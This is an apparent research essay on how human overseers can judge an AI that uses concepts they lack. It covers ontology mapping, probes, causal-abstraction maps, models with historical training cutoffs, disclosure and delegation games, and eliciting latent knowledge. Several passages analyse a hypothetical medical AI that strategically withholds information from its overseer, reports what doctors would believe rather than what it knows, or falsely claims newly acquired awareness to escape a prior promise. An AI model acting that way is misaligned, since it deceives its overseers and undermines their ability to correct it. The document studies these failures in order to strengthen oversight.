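Mismatched categories cause a practical problem when engineers define an AI's goal using one set of categories and the AI then adopts another. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's *ontology* is its model of its environment. His example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a given temperature, and which understands temperature in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so it needs a way to determine which states in the new model satisfy the old goal.

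He treats an ontology as a finite set of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Call the old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁. The method finds a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. A new state j then has the average value of the old states it maps to:

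U₁(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ U₀(i)

To choose φ, the method also finds a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. The two maps should make these approximations as close as possible, along with the matching ones for predicting the old ontology from the new:

T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ and A₁ ≈ A₀ φ

The approximation on the left means that one can translate a new state into the old ontology, work out what the action does there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new ontology predicts. The other approximation means that a state and its translation should lead the agent to expect the same observations. A search program adjusts both maps to reduce the total error.

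In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The map below is the best result from ten searches. The last column shows what the same map would do to a different goal.

| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second cell from the left |
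|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal stays the same because the agent can identify the right end in both ontologies. With the other goal, the middle cell gets half the target's value, although nobody decided that it should.

The translation is also less accurate than it looks in the table. In the new corridor, a step right from the middle cell always leads to the fourth cell. But if one translates the middle cell into the old ontology, takes the step there and translates the result back, the published matrices give the fourth cell a probability of only about 36%, and the right end about 50%.

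de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is not computationally feasible for large ontologies. It also requires somebody to write out both ontologies, which nobody can yet do for a large trained network. And it cannot restore a distinction that the new ontology has lost. If an AI's new categories merge patients who want to stop treatment with patients who do not, every choice of φ gives the merged patients a single value, however differently the overseer values the two cases.

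### What a linear probe can miss

To find out whether a network has a concept, engineers often use a *linear probe*. They run the medical AI on many patients whose wishes they know and record its activations h for each. They then fit weights v and a constant b so that v·h + b is positive for patients who want to stop and negative for the others. If the formula also predicts well for new patients, the activations contain information about r in a simple form.

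A linear probe of the AI with {t, c} can find a concept the AI doesn't use and miss one it could define. Suppose the AI stores t and c as two numbers, each 1 for true and 0 for false. The formula t + c − 1.5 is positive only when both are true, so a probe finds r perfectly, even if the AI never uses the two together. But no weighted sum of t and c picks out w. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, a linear probe for w is right about at most three of the four. This failure reflects the limits of linear probes, since the AI has everything needed to define w.

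*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites strong evidence that networks store some concepts in ways that no linear formula captures.

A probe can also fail because the AI lacks information about particular patients, even if it has the relevant concept. Suppose the AI has the concept of wanting to stop, but its scans and blood tests contain no clue about which patients want to. Its activations then cannot separate patients who want to stop from those who don't, so every probe fails even though the AI is only uncertain about r, not unaware of it.

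### Why an unrestricted map finds almost anything

Engineers could replace the linear formula with a more flexible probe, such as a second neural network, but that probe may learn to compute r itself from whatever the activations contain. Engineers would then learn little about the AI from the probe's success. Researchers therefore began to test whether changing the supposed concept inside the network changes what the network does. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind such tests.

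The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be following. One of the tasks that Sutter and colleagues use has sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The test then has three steps:

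1. Find a map that rearranges the network's activations so that one part of them holds this variable.
2. Run the network on the sentence, but replace that part with its value from another sentence, where the giver was named first.
3. Check whether the network now answers "Kristi", as the algorithm would.

Researchers measure how well the algorithm fits by the share of trials in which the network gives the algorithm's answer. They usually allow only linear maps, but the definition also permits nonlinear ones. Sutter and colleagues prove that without the linear restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that does the task, under assumptions they consider reasonable. The main assumptions are that the activations at every layer still determine the input, and that every layer has some activations that would produce each possible answer. A flexible enough map can then recover the whole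 input, calculate any variable the algorithm uses, and write back activations that make the network give the required answer.

The theorem covers only networks that can do the task, but the experiments also tested networks that can't. With flexible maps, the mango algorithm fitted untrained language models with random weights in 100% of trials. It could also be made to fit small trained models that had never learned the task, though less well. In another task, which involved determining whether two comparisons gave the same result, the most flexible maps reached over 80% on an untrained network.

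If engineers used such a map to search the medical AI for r, they might well find it whether or not the AI used r. They would also find it in an untrained copy if the input contained enough information to work out r.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the mango task, these came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained version of a 410-million-parameter model, as one would expect if training had created the variable. But this restriction assumes that networks store concepts linearly, so a poor fit may again mean only that the assumption is wrong.

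Another reply is to measure how complex a map needs to be. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly from the start of training onward, while one- and two-layer maps fitted perfectly only later. An overseer could ask how complex a map must be to find r in the AI, rather than whether r is there. This is similar to asking how long a definition of r must be in the AI's own concepts. The answer would be a matter of degree, and Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Earlier researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it.

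Another objection is that the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that such a map may be extremely overfitted, and that the proof does not guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. This is a good objection to reading too much into the theorem, but it is weaker against the experiments, in which they learned the maps from data and tested them on held-out examples.

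Requiring causal effects rules out a concept that the network stores but ignores, provided the engineers also limit the map. Without a limit, the map can produce the effects itself. Even an overseer with good evidence of having found r would not know from that alone how to make the AI report it honestly. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

### Models that have never read about the modern world

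A search method is easier to judge on a system whose gaps researchers already know. They can build such a system by training a language model only on text written before a certain year. Economists did this so that the outcome could not be in a forecasting model's training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of these models, with cutoffs from 1913 to 2024, and adds Polish models trained on pre-1918 text.

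Grigorian and Yaghoobian (*TimeCapsule*, 2026) trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875, then prompted it with words for later inventions. After "computer", it wrote that the right lung was "enlarged and hypertrophied". After "internet", it wrote about the sea. They call this *ontological repair*, meaning that the model uses Victorian ideas to interpret an unfamiliar thing. In their account, the model went from computers to calculation, then to statistics of life and death, and then to diseased lungs.

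The chain is ingenious, but only one continuation supports it. A weak model will continue almost any word with something from its training text, and medical works made up 7% of the documents. Grigorian and Yaghoobian could have tested their account with invented words. If the model had also continued "dromputer" with a passage about lungs, there would be little reason to think it was interpreting anything.

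They have better evidence that the model divides familiar things differently. They compared how it and a modern model arrange fifty words related to civilisation and empire. In the Victorian model, "progress" was close to "conquest", "empire" and "missionary". In the modern one, it was close to "improvement", "invention" and "machine". A search for "progress" would find the word in both models but would not show this difference. Some of the difference may come from the models' designs, since the modern one is a different type.

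*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, using a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from 1700 to 1913. The researchers collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how improbable a description of each event was under historical models and a modern one. Under the historical models, improbability began to rise for events around the cutoff and stayed higher for later events, while under the modern model it stayed flat. So the measure does detect a gap when averaged over many events.

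Questions about single events were much less informative. Luo and colleagues asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and give their dates. The table shows how often two of the models gave a fully correct answer.

| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 model, best version | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| talkie (1930 cutoff), conversational version | 34.5% | 0.0% |

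The 1913 model fails on about 94% of events from before its cutoff and nearly 100% of those from after it. A failure therefore multiplies the odds that the event came after the cutoff by only about 1.07. For talkie, a stronger model, a failure multiplies them by about 1.5. An overseer who asks a weak model about r and gets no sensible answer learns almost nothing about whether the model has the concept.

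These events are also mostly tests of ignorance. A model from 1913 has the concepts of a war, a president and a treaty, so it could conceive of the First World War without knowing that it would happen. Digital computers are a better test of missing concepts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a programming test of talkie and smaller models of the same kind, all trained on text from before 1931. Each model received a few short Python programs as examples and had 100 attempts at each problem to write a new one. The models did far worse than similar ones trained on the web, but they solved some problems, and larger models did better.

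For its most impressive solution, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by copying that function and changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is plausible, but people knew well before 1931 that subtraction undoes addition, so talkie may have applied an old concept to unfamiliar symbols. All the correct solutions were single lines or small changes to the examples, so they don't show that talkie acquired the concept of a computer program from its prompt.

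*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* tests whether a model can rediscover physics missing from its training text. It started from 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. Its developer then used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on the developer's physics evaluation. The score is hard to interpret as rediscovery because someone who knows modern physics presumably chose which reasoning to reward, and the rewards may have passed on some of that knowledge.

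Even the gaps in these models' knowledge are not entirely reliable. Talkie has some information about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced their own model's knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a publication that libraries had dated by the year of its first volume. They also report that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

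### Models with one subject removed

Researchers can also remove a single subject from otherwise modern training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an attempt to produce a model that durably lacks knowledge related to biological weapons, rather than one that learned the material and then learned not to reveal it. The researchers used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, then a small classifier to select which of those to drop.

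*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. It tested filtering out individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a model can learn from a few medical phrases in a text about something else. For the largest models, token filtering made learning medicine take about 7,000 times as much computation. Researchers could still align these models on medicine, that is, train them to handle medical requests in a chosen way. A model may need only the coarse concept of a medical question to do this, even if it lacks most of the finer concepts a doctor would use to answer one.

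A model can quickly learn a subject that was mostly removed from its training data. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 3% of the usual documents about the programming language Rust. When the researchers restored the missing documents, the model closed much of the gap with a few per cent of the Rust text that an unfiltered model had needed to learn from scratch.

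The filtered model had presumably read plenty about other programming languages, so it already had many of the concepts that Rust requires. Its poor performance before the documents were restored would have been a poor measure of how much it was missing. The overseer could therefore also test whether the AI lacks r by teaching it r from examples and counting how many it needs. If a handful are enough, it probably already had the concepts that make up r. She should run the test on a copy, because the teaching changes the AI.

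Models with known gaps are most useful as controls. Levine and colleagues built a twin of talkie with the same design but modern training data. If a probe for a post-1930 concept, such as the transistor, succeeds equally well on both models, its success on the twin does not show that the twin has the concept. If the probe fails on both, its failure on talkie is uninformative, because it also missed the concept in the twin, which almost certainly has it.

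The hospital could build similar controls for r. Engineers would train some networks on records that include patients' wishes and others on records without them, then confirm by other means that only the first set had learned to use r. Suppose their search reported r in 95% of the networks that had it and in 5% of those that did not. Failing to find r in the medical AI would then multiply the odds that it lacks r by 19, provided the AI is similar enough to the controls. If it stores concepts quite differently, the figure could be much too high.

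## What an overseer can learn from a system that is aware of more

The overseer can at best learn from a search for r whether the medical AI has one of her concepts. She still lacks q, the scan pattern, and has to decide whether to follow advice that depends on it. She may not need the concept. A cancer patient can take an oncologist's advice without understanding tumour genetics, as long as she learns how likely the treatment is to work and what it will do to her. Similarly, if the AI tells the overseer that a patient will probably relapse without drug b, she learns what the pattern means for something she cares about.

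### Judging by consequences

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer doubts that people could guide an AI far more capable than themselves with their own concepts. Nobody can give an example of an option that people could never conceive of, so Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants. In one story, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from the colony. They identify a deadly fungus but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another, the humans act freely and get satisfaction from killing anteaters. They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies so that they have anteaters to kill. Some ants die as a result, and the ants have no way to understand what an anteater farm is.

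If the ants could count their dead, they would still have had grounds to object to the farms. Looking at consequences helps less in a third story, where a council of humans tries to decide whether ants would want to travel at close to the speed of light. Ants have no view about this, and it is unclear how anyone could describe the result in terms that would let them form one.

Conitzer allows that AI may never be as far above people as people are above ants, in which case people could still contribute usefully with enough effort and help. The hospital is an easier case because the overseer can define a relapse and check whether one happened. But a relapse may take months to appear, and until then she depends on which information the AI gives her.

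### Why silence usually gives a seller away

Economists have a standard argument that a party who can prove the facts will reveal all of them. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, explain it with restaurant hygiene ratings from A to F. An A restaurant displays its rating, so customers infer that a restaurant displaying no rating has a B or worse. B restaurants then display theirs to avoid being mistaken for something lower. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade, until only F restaurants have nothing to gain from displaying their rating. Economists have used such arguments to conclude that many financial disclosures need no regulation.

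In *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021) apply the argument to a product with two features. The first is L (low) or H (high), and the second is 0 or ∗. A value of ∗ makes a high product better and a low product worse. The seller knows both features and can prove them.

Suppose a buyer would order 1 unit of L∗, 3 of L0, 6 of H0 and 8 of H∗. She thinks the four are equally likely, and when she is unsure she orders the average. If she knows about both features, she would at first order 4.5 units from a seller who proves nothing. Sellers of H0 and H∗ can get larger orders by proving what they have, so she infers that a silent seller has L0 or L∗ and orders 2. The L0 seller can then get an order of 3 by proving what he has, which leaves only the L∗ seller silent, and the buyer orders 1 from him.

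This reasoning works only if the buyer is cautious, since an optimistic buyer could believe that a silent seller has H∗. Heifetz and colleagues therefore require each player to give some probability to every strategy of the other player that earlier rounds of reasoning have not eliminated. They prove that the buyer then assumes the worst quality that the seller's evidence allows.

Now suppose the buyer has never conceived of the second feature. She treats every L product as L0 and every H product as H0.

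| Product | Order if she knows both features | Order if she starts with only the first | What the seller proves in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∗ | 1 | 3 | L only |
| L0 | 3 | 3 | L, with nothing to gain by adding 0 |
| H0 | 6 | 6 | H, with nothing to gain by adding 0 |
| H∗ | 8 | 8 | H and ∗ |

The L∗ seller now gets an order for 3 units instead of 1. The buyer still treats silence about the first feature as bad news, but she infers nothing from silence about the second because she is unaware of that feature. In the same way, a medical AI that wanted doctors to prescribe drug b would mention the pattern q only when q favoured b.

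Experiments suggest that people are not cautious enough even about features they know. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) cites evidence that with a single feature, senders often withhold unfavourable information and receivers are too optimistic about what they have not seen. In *Disclosure under Unawareness*, Li and Schipper ran a laboratory game in which some buyers were uncertain about one feature and had no conception of the other. Heifetz and colleagues say such experiments partly support the prediction that sellers will not reveal everything.

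### Judges who hear from both sides

A competitor of the L∗ seller would tell the buyer about the second feature. Heifetz and colleagues cite research on election campaigns, where competition between candidates and negative campaigning both affect how much voters learn. A hospital could likewise have a second AI argue against the first one's recommendations.

This would help only if the second AI also had the concept q and something to gain by raising it, and if the judge could understand the argument. In the product example, a buyer fully understands the second feature as soon as a seller mentions it. But an overseer who hears that a scan "shows pattern q" has learned only a label, and if two AIs disagree about whether q matters, she may have no way to choose between them. She could ask each AI to predict which patients will relapse, then trust the more accurate one about relapse, but she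 still would not understand the argument.

### Whether a wary overseer can read silence

In the logic with quantifiers, an overseer can know that the AI has some concept she lacks. The buyer in Halpern and Piermont's model can know the same about the seller, but Halpern and Piermont assume that her beliefs don't change when he reveals nothing. She might do better if his silence made her more suspicious.

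Suppose the buyer of the two-feature product is suspicious and orders 1 unit less from any seller who tells her nothing new. The L0 seller now explains the second feature, because he would get 3 units by explaining it and 2 by staying silent. The L∗ seller still stays silent, because he would get only 1 unit by explaining and 2 by staying silent. Once an L0 seller has explained the second feature, the buyer can ask every later seller about it. To remove the L∗ seller's advantage from silence immediately, she would have to cut the order by at least 2 units, but she cannot work out that number without knowing what she is missing.

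A single AI that handles every patient can avoid this trap by never mentioning q. It may do so if it gains from hiding q, because explaining q in a case where it is harmless would let the overseer ask about it in every later case. The overseer must also limit her suspicion, since the AI can never prove that it has no further concepts. If she distrusts it equally however much it reveals, it gains nothing by revealing more.

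An AI may also keep quiet about good news because it expects its overseer to misunderstand. Halpern and Piermont give an example with restaurants of quality 1, 2 and 3. A customer values a meal at its quality and gives the three qualities probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so with no rating she will pay 1.75. A restaurant of quality 2 can show her a rating that proves its quality. If she understands the rating, she will pay 2. If she takes it to mean "1 or 2", she will pay only 1.33. A restaurant that earns whatever she is willing to pay should show the rating only if it thinks she is more than 62.5% likely to understand it. So the AI's silence about q might mean that q is bad news, or just that the AI expects the overseer to misunderstand.

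### Delegating to an agent with more options

An overseer often lets an AI act within limits instead of checking each decision. Auster and Pavoni's *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (2024) studies a principal who must set such limits for an agent without knowing all the options. The agent is aware of more options and can tell her about some of them before she sets the limits.

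To apply one of their examples to the hospital, suppose that treatments range in intensity from 0 to 100. The AI's ideal intensity for a patient is equally likely to be anywhere in this range, and the overseer's ideal is always 10 lower. Only the AI can tell what a given patient needs. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the treatment's intensity and its own ideal.

If the overseer knows of every treatment, she should allow everything up to 80. When the AI wants more than 80, its ideal averages 90 and hers averages 80. But suppose she has never thought of any treatment between 70 and 90. The AI then does best to tell her about the treatments up to about 72 and from about 88 upwards, and keep quiet about those in between. She would like to set the limit at 80 but knows of nothing there. Since 72 and 88 are equally far from 80, she is willing to allow 88. We calculated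 the average losses from the model:

| Situation | Overseer's loss | AI's loss |
|---|---|---|
| She knows of every treatment and allows up to 80 | 87 | 27 |
| The AI hides the treatments between 72 and 88 | 95 | 9 |
| She gives every patient the same treatment, at 40 | 833 | 933 |

Hiding the moderate treatments cuts the AI's loss by about two-thirds and raises hers by about 10%. She is still much better off than if she ignored what the AI knows about each patient. Her loss rises only slightly here because her goals and the AI's are nearly the same.

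She could also protect herself without learning about every treatment. If she already knew of the one at 80, the AI could do no better than reveal everything. But she would not know to look for that treatment unless she already knew the whole range.

Auster and Pavoni found a similar pattern when they surveyed about 1,400 customers of Italian investment firms. Less knowledgeable investors reported smaller menus of products, which they perceived as more extreme.

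It also matters whether the overseer lists permitted or forbidden treatments. The two lists set the same limits if she knows every treatment. Otherwise, a list of forbidden treatments leaves the AI free to use any she has never thought of, and the AI has no reason to tell her about them.

She could instead permit a list and let the AI propose additions once it has seen a patient. Auster and Pavoni show that this benefits her in cases like this one if what she already knows is held fixed. But the AI may then reveal less at the start, because it can bring up the right treatment later. In our example, she gains overall only if she already knows of a treatment within about 12 points of 80.

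The overseer also learns less from a proposal than a fully aware overseer would. If the AI proposes a treatment at 73, a fully aware overseer could work out the AI's exact preferences by considering why it did not propose 72 or 74. An overseer who has only just heard of 73 can infer only that the AI prefers it to the treatments on her list. She will therefore sometimes accept a proposal she should have refused.

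### Getting a more aware party to speak

A principal can learn some of what she is unaware of from a more aware agent without any special effort. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) considers a principal who hires a contractor without knowing his costs. If she has failed to imagine only some high costs, a contractor with those costs will tell her, because otherwise she will not offer a contract worth accepting. No contractor will tell her if she has failed to imagine only some low costs, since a low-cost contractor profits from terms meant for someone more expensive, and the others would look worse by comparison. An AI that wanted more computing time might likewise mention a complication its overseer had not thought of, but it would have no reason to mention a shortcut.

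Piermont (2023), in *Iterated Revelation*, asks what a decision maker can promise to make an expert reveal everything. In his example, an investor has never thought about exchange rates, which are equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. He and his broker get these payoffs from three assets:

| Asset | Investor, favourable rate | Investor, unfavourable rate | Broker, either rate |
|---|---|---|---|
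| X | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 0 | 4 |

If the broker says nothing, the investor buys Y, which is worth 3 on average to him and 2 to her. If she explains exchange rates, he chooses X when the rate is favourable and Y when it is not. This raises his average to 5 but cuts hers to 1, so she says nothing.

Now suppose he promises to keep Y unless she agrees to a replacement. She can explain exchange rates without risk. The best plan for him that she will accept is Z when the rate is favourable and Y when it is not, which gives him 4 and her 3. (The paper prints a different plan here, but by its own payoffs that plan would give the investor only 2.)

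Piermont proves that any scheme that guarantees full revelation is equivalent to one in which the decision maker repeats a promise of this kind as the expert reveals more. If the decision maker cannot make a credible promise, no scheme can guarantee full revelation. At each stage, a cautious decision maker can act as if the expert has nothing more to reveal and choose the best plan the expert will accept, so he does not have to guess what the expert is holding back.

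An overseer who copied this scheme would have to let the AI veto changes to its instructions, which would be dangerous if the original instructions turned out to be harmful. The scheme also assumes that the expert is aware of everything the decision maker is. Piermont finds that when each can describe plans the other cannot, there is in general no efficient mechanism that also gives both parties reason to reveal what they know. The medical AI and its overseer are in this position, because it lacks r and she lacks q.

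### Asking the system what it knows

Unlike the investor, an overseer of an AI can train it to answer her questions. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the main difficulty in doing so in their report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the screen will still show a diamond. The AI may have represented the trick in order to predict the video, but a person watching the screen would notice nothing wrong.

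They wanted to train a *reporter*, a part of the system that uses the AI's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would supply the answers in cases where they were confident, and training would reward the reporter for matching them. At least two kinds of reporter could do well:

- A *direct translator* works out what the AI's internal activity implies about the diamond and reports that.
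- A *human simulator* works out what a person looking at the evidence would believe and reports that.

In the hospital, the overseer might train a reporter to say whether a patient has an infection. Suppose the pattern q reveals some infections that doctors miss.

| Patient | What the AI has detected | What a doctor would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious infection | infection | infection | yes | yes |
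| No infection | no infection | no infection | no | no |
| Infection visible only through q | infection | no infection | yes | no |

If the training data contain only the first two kinds of patient, both reporters get everything right, so the data don't favor either one. Mistakes in the data favor the human simulator. If doctors label 1,000 patients and miss 20 infections of the third kind, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches only 980. Better doctors would make fewer mistakes, but a reporter could still learn to simulate those doctors.

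The translator may not be simple enough for training to favour it. If the AI divides the world into different categories from ours, the translation may be long and complicated, while the AI may already have a good model of how doctors think. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the translator and, for each, described a possible AI for which it would fail. These are worst cases, so they do not show that an ordinary training run would produce a human simulator.

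The problem they posed is modest in one way, since the overseer asks only about diamonds or infections, which she already has concepts for, and does not ask the AI to teach her q. She would learn from a direct translator what q implies for her questions, which is often all she needs, but not which questions she has failed to ask.

Research from 2025 and 2026 bears on parts of this problem but does not remove the ambiguity. A powerful reporter, like the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues studied, may compute an answer itself instead of finding it in the AI. Natural language autoencoders are more promising in one respect. They learn by rebuilding activations, so they get no direct reward for agreeing with a doctor, though they may still use words with meanings other than the usual ones.

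Researchers could test a reporter by creating the gap on purpose. They could show doctors blurred scans, train the reporter on the doctors' answers, and then check its answers against the sharp scans. If it was right where the doctors had been wrong, it would have done more than simulate them. But this would test it on a distinction the researchers could draw themselves, and it might do worse on one that no human can draw.

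### Commitments made before a new idea

An overseer may also rely on an AI's commitments, such as a promise to follow a certain plan. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an agent should do when it commits to a plan and then thinks of a possibility that would have changed its mind. They focus on *updateless* agents, which follow the plan that looked best before they saw any evidence. Sticking to a plan can help an agent in bargaining, because others give way when they know it won't back down. This advantage may tempt advanced AI systems to commit before they have thought of everything relevant.

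Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each must dare or swerve. Alice faces a predictor who foresees her whole plan and moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. If she plans to dare whatever happens, a normal predictor will swerve, but a "crazy" one will dare anyway. If the predictor is crazy with probability p, this plan gives her −10p on average. Planning to swerve if the predictor dares gives her −1, which is better when p is above 0.1.

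Suppose Alice has never conceived of a crazy predictor and commits to daring. Then she sees the predictor dare, and the possibility occurs to her. A *closed-minded* agent would still dare, as planned. An *open-minded* agent works out what probability she would have needed to give the crazy predictor at the start, had she thought of it, and follows the plan that would have been best given that probability. If the probability is 0.2, daring is worth −2 and swerving −1, so she swerves. An agent that updated on evidence would raise this probability after seeing the predictor dare, but she does not.

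Others can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. A normal predictor who knows about it can dare on purpose to make her consider that the predictor might be crazy, and she will then get −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that keeps its old plan whenever revising it would make it exploitable, but that agent will crash if the predictor really is crazy. They prefer the exploitable agent because it follows the plan it would have chosen if it had been aware of more. This is reasonable if Alice's new probability is a good one, but it gives her opponents a reason to influence what she thinks of.

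### Telling awareness growth from a change of mind

Macé and colleagues describe awareness growth from the agent's perspective. In the rest of this section, we apply their idea to an overseer who watches the agent from outside, using an argument we derived ourselves.

Awareness growth is easy to confuse with other changes, even for the person experiencing it. Someone who realises for the first time that she might be living in a computer simulation has become aware of a new possibility. If she later sees that an argument she accepts makes it likely, she has only reasoned further about that possibility. Learning Newton's physics usually involves both kinds of change. Most students have never thought of the law that force equals mass times acceleration, but some have already imagined a pushed object that never slows down in empty space and thought it unlikely.

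Now imagine someone who watches Alice's game and has no concept of a crazy predictor. He sees her commit to daring and then swerve. At least three histories fit what he sees:

| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Her awareness grew | she had no concept of a crazy predictor | she has the concept and sets p at 0.2 |
| Her prior changed | she had the concept and set p at 0.05 | she sets p at 0.2 |
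| She reasoned further | she set p at 0.2 but had not worked out what daring was worth | she works out that it is worth −2 |

In every row, Alice first has reason to dare, or thinks she has, and then has reason to swerve. The observer cannot state the difference between the rows, because describing any of them requires the concept he lacks. With quantifiers, he could consider that she became aware of *something*, but her swerve would be just as likely if she had only changed her prior or finished a calculation.

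Alice's own explanation may not settle the matter. As Piermont points out, a more aware party can always pretend to be a less aware one, while the reverse is impossible. An AI that already had a concept when it made a promise could therefore try to get out of the promise by claiming to have acquired the concept later.

The overseer can sometimes catch this without learning the concept. Suppose the medical AI promised in January to give every patient over 80 drug a unless a doctor objected. In June it starts giving some of them drug b, saying it has discovered a new pattern in their scans. She can ask it to mark the scans from the previous year that show the pattern. If it had already been treating those patients differently from otherwise similar ones, it was probably drawing the distinction before it made the promise. If it had not, she learns less, because it may have had the concept and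 not used it.

Engineers could also give a copy of the AI saved in January more time to think but no new scans. If the copy also decides to give drug b, the AI did not need new data to change its mind. But thinking can lead to new concepts as well as new conclusions, so this test would not show whether the AI's awareness had grown.

She also cannot ask the AI to list in January every discovery that would release it from the promise, because it cannot list possibilities it has not conceived of. She can instead require it to propose any change of plan and wait for approval, as in Auster and Pavoni's model with later proposals. She could then judge the new plan by its expected effect on her patients, regardless of whether the AI had found a new concept, changed its prior or reasoned further. This would work for most prescriptions, but not for decisions as fast as Alice's.
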